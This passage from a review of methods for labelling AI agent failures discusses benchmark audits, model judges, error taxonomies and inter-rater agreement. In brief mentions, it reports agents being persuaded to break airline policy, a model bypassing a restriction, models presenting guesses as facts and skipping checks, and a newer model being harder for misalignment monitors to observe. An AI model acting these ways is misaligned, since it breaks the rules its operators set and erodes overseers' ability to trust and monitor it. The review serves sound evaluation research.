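Dubois and colleagues found it hard to choose the size of the validation set and list it among their open questions. They settled on 25% of their transcripts, following an earlier METR project. (A validation set of 400 would be 32% of the 1,247 transcripts the guide describes, not 25%.) A fixed percentage is an odd rule, because the precision of a scanner's estimated sensitivity depends mostly on how many real examples of a category the sample contains. If a scanner finds 90% of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 79% to 96% with 50 real examples, and 85% to 93% with 200. If the category applies to 5% of transcripts, a random sample needs about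 1,000 transcripts to contain 50 examples. It makes more sense to decide how many examples of each category the team needs and then sample until it has them.

### Faulty tasks in an airline test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) go further than the guide in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They argue that nobody should trust an agent's benchmark score without reading the logs. A score can misstate what the agent can do, fail to predict how it will perform in real use, and hide dangerous actions it took on the way to a correct result. They don't claim that reading logs is sufficient.

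Kirgis and colleagues' main example is the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer and has to follow the airline's written policy. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed. Two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed failed runs, and the researchers then checked each task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading.

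The researchers measured how often each of 13 agents completed a task on all five attempts. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they removed the faulty tasks, which made up exactly half of the total. The average on the faulty tasks must therefore have been about 1.6%.

This is a strong case for auditing a test before labelling reasoning failures. The size of the correction is less certain, because the judges looked for faults only where a run had failed. A task that agents could pass without doing the work would have stayed in the test, so the audit was always likely to raise the scores. The judges probably also knew which runs had failed. According to the main text, they did not see the recorded result, but the first step in their instructions was to check whether the run had failed.

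One objection to model judges is that they reintroduce the problems of automatic scoring. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. That is probably right for a question such as whether an agent deleted a database, but it is less convincing for questions that call for interpretation. In their audit, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, and the researchers agreed on only 23 of them.

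They also used a judge to count how often the simulated customer persuaded an agent to break the policy. This happened with GPT-4 Turbo about four times as often as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their scores were similar. That difference would matter to a company choosing a customer-service agent. But the paper's appendix compares the judge with human labels only on the faulty tasks, so the persuasion counts rely on the judge alone.

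### Taxonomies that models build

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues automated almost the whole process. Their method, ErrorMap, uses a language model to compare each wrong answer with the answer key and with other models' correct answers, then label the first major error. The model then groups these labels into categories and assigns each error to one. This produced the 17 categories of ErrorAtlas.

One published example shows how much the labels depend on the answer key. Asked "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o replied that Tasmar is a brand name for the drug tolcapone and explained what it does. The answer key also lists the inactive ingredients, such as lactose and iron oxide, so the judge recorded "Omission of Required Ingredient List", although the question doesn't clearly ask for a full list. None of the 17 categories covers faults in the question or the key.

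They validated the categories mainly with another language model. They gave it an error, the assigned category and a second category picked at random, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a random alternative is usually easy to rule out. For example, someone might reasonably hesitate between "logical reasoning error" and "incomplete reasoning", but when the first was the assigned category, the second would be the alternative only about once in 16 times.

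In a more informative check, they reworded the judge's prompt, ran it again and compared the old and new labels by hand on 100 examples. In 75, both labels described the same problem but differed in detail or specificity. In the other 25, the new label named a different error, and we can't tell which label was better because no people labelled the failures independently. The broad list of categories was more stable, as a larger sample with a reworded prompt reproduced most of it, with 88% precision and recall. ErrorAtlas therefore seems more reliable as a list of possible errors than as a measure of how often each occurs.

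In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies*, Cemri and colleagues test each agent system's taxonomy before anyone uses it. Four models use it to label five new traces, then discuss their disagreements. The taxonomy passes if their average kappa on broad areas of failure reaches 0.75 and it covers enough of the errors. Otherwise, the models revise it and try five more traces, for up to five rounds. As in calibration rounds with human reviewers, stopping at the first good result makes a pass by chance more likely.

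Cemri and colleagues say that this test establishes consistency, not correctness. To check correctness, they compared the models' labels with those that four software engineers had already given to 117 traces from *TRAIL*. The two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.725 for broad areas of failure. When the same models used *TRAIL*'s hand-written categories under a simpler procedure, kappa was 0.516, compared with 0.682 for the new taxonomy, so the new taxonomy at least did not reduce agreement with the experts.

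However, kappa against the experts was only about 0.34 for the detailed categories, the ones a developer would use to choose a repair. These categories may still give useful hints to an agent reviewing its own work, but counts of individual categories deserve much less confidence than a reader would infer from the 0.725.

### Surveys of published failures

Some taxonomies of reasoning failures are built without reading traces. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts the findings of other papers by both the kind of reasoning and the kind of failure. The reasoning can be informal, formal or embodied (involving the physical world). Fundamental failures come from how models are built and trained, application-specific failures appear in particular fields, and robustness failures appear when a small change to a question changes the answer.

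A survey like this is a good place to look for failures that a team's own traces may not contain, but its categories are hard to use as labels. For example, the survey lists anchoring based on experiments that compared many answers, but a reviewer with a single trace has no second version to compare it with. The categories also overlap by design. Song and colleagues classify cognitive biases as both fundamental failures and robustness failures. This overlap does little harm in a survey, but reviewers would constantly disagree if a codebook allowed only one label.

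### Who agrees with whom

Papers use "agreement" for comparisons between people, between a person and a model, and between models. The airline audit allows all three on the same 50 tasks, because a team at Amazon had separately looked for faults in them. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that work only after finishing their own. They report the counts, from which kappa can be calculated:

| Who judged the tasks | Same verdict | Kappa |
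|---|---|---|
| Kirgis's team and Amazon's team | 41 of 50 | 0.64 |
| Kirgis's team and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 of 50 | 0.60 |
| Kirgis's team and GPT-5 | 36 of 50 | 0.44 |
| Amazon's team and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 of 50 | 0.64 |
| Amazon's team and GPT-5 | 35 of 50 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 of 50 | 0.54 |

Claude agreed with Amazon's team as well as the two human teams agreed with each other, which is a good result for a judge. The two models also agreed with each other on 80% of tasks, nearly as often as the two teams did, but they had a shared habit of flagging too much. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude 33, against 25 and 24 for the human teams. Someone who had only the models' verdicts would have had no sign of this. (The rows for Kirgis's team may be somewhat flattering to the models, because that team checked the tasks after the models had flagged some of them.)

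*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, a single-author paper (Calboreanu, 2026), examines the written specifications for seven AI agents that handle a company's backlog of work tickets. Labelling faults in these specifications poses the same problem as labelling failures in reasoning traces. Over nine rounds, Claude models found 51 inconsistencies in about 7,150 lines. For example, one agent wrote a field called "priority_score" where the next expected "fix_priority".

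Calboreanu alone sorted the 51 defects into seven categories. The abstract reports an "inter-rater reliability check" with a kappa of 0.80 for category and 0.46 for severity. Four language models each labelled 18 of the defects, and their most common answer was used as the second rating, though most readers would assume that a person provided it.

With so few cases, the 95% intervals are wide, at 0.56 to 1.00 for the category and 0.01 to 0.81 for severity. The models also saw only short descriptions of the defects, not the specifications. Much of the interpretation had already gone into those descriptions, so the 0.80 mostly measures whether a reader can guess the category from the description. It doesn't measure whether two people who found the same defect would describe and classify it alike.

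The body of the paper is much clearer than the abstract. Calboreanu explains who the second rater was and says that the models are no substitute for a person. He also examines the three disagreements about category. In all three, the models chose "misleading text" where he had chosen something more specific, so he knows which definitions to sharpen.

In another test that more teams could copy, Calboreanu planted five defects in a small invented specification and gave it to models from four companies, three times each. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five every time. Claude Opus 4.8 missed one defect in one run, and Grok 4.3 missed a different one in all three. Because the right answers were known, the test measures whether the models find real faults, which agreement alone cannot establish. However, five defects are very few, and planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones.

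### Failure categories in system cards

Developers publish a *system card* with each major model to describe its abilities and risks, and some cards now include failure analysis. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on it, the card draws on 886 real sessions of internal use. It describes five cases in detail and six recurring patterns of failure, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

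How much checking such patterns need depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a safety analysis may need only a few confirmed incidents, which anyone can verify by reading them. One well-documented session in which a model bypassed a restriction is worth publishing regardless of who found it. But to check a developer's claim that its next model presents guesses as facts half as often, readers would need to know how the developer chose the sessions, who labelled them, and whether the same people or judge labelled both models' sessions. They would also need agreement figures for that category, because reviewers have to decide what the model had grounds to believe.

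OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes automatic monitoring for misalignment, behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends, in all external use where the model calls tools. The card also reports that GPT-6 Astra's "monitorability" has decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, so monitors are less able to detect what it is doing. This makes the two models' failures harder to compare, because fewer flagged problems in the newer model could mean that it behaves better or that its problems are harder to see. Separate human checks on each model's traces would help to distinguish these explanations, though people may miss some of the same problems.

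### Recent work against the six questions

| | Dubois and colleagues, refusal scanner | Kirgis and colleagues, airline audit | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, ErrorAtlas | Cemri and colleagues, adaptive taxonomies | Calboreanu, specification audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels from two or more people | No, one researcher | Yes, from two unconnected teams | No | Uses existing labels from four experts | No, one author |
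| Agreement for each category | No | No | No | For broad and detailed levels only | No, but discusses each disagreement on category |
| Outcome hidden | Not mentioned | Doubtful | No, failures only | Not mentioned | Does not apply |
| Test checked for faults | Partly, through refusals | Yes, all 50 tasks | No | Not mentioned | Does not apply |
| Judge compared with people on new cases | Only before the definition changed | No, same tasks | No, compared with another model | Compared with experts, but unclear if cases were new | No |
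| Published material | Scanner code | Verdicts for every task | Code, taxonomy and data | Code | Both sets of labels |

(The entries describe what each paper reports, and a team may have done more than it wrote down.)

The last row is the most encouraging. Anyone can recalculate the kappas for the airline audit or dispute one of Calboreanu's labels, and a few years of shared labels would make it much easier to see which categories people can apply. Kirgis and colleagues also call for a public register of known faults in each benchmark, because reports of them are now scattered across papers, blog posts and social media.

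Other studies do better on the first two criteria. In Harbor-Index, IMProofBench and Beesetty's study, people labelled the same cases independently, and the researchers measured agreement on individual categories, although Beesetty did so for only one category. MAST and AutoResearchEval meet at least the first criterion, while the bias labels in OncoRounds meet neither.

Hiding the outcome is still the least common of the six practices, even though it takes very little effort with a model judge. Adding a second human rater need not take much work either, at least on a small sample. Calboreanu's 18 descriptions are short enough that one knowledgeable colleague could probably have labelled them in an afternoon.
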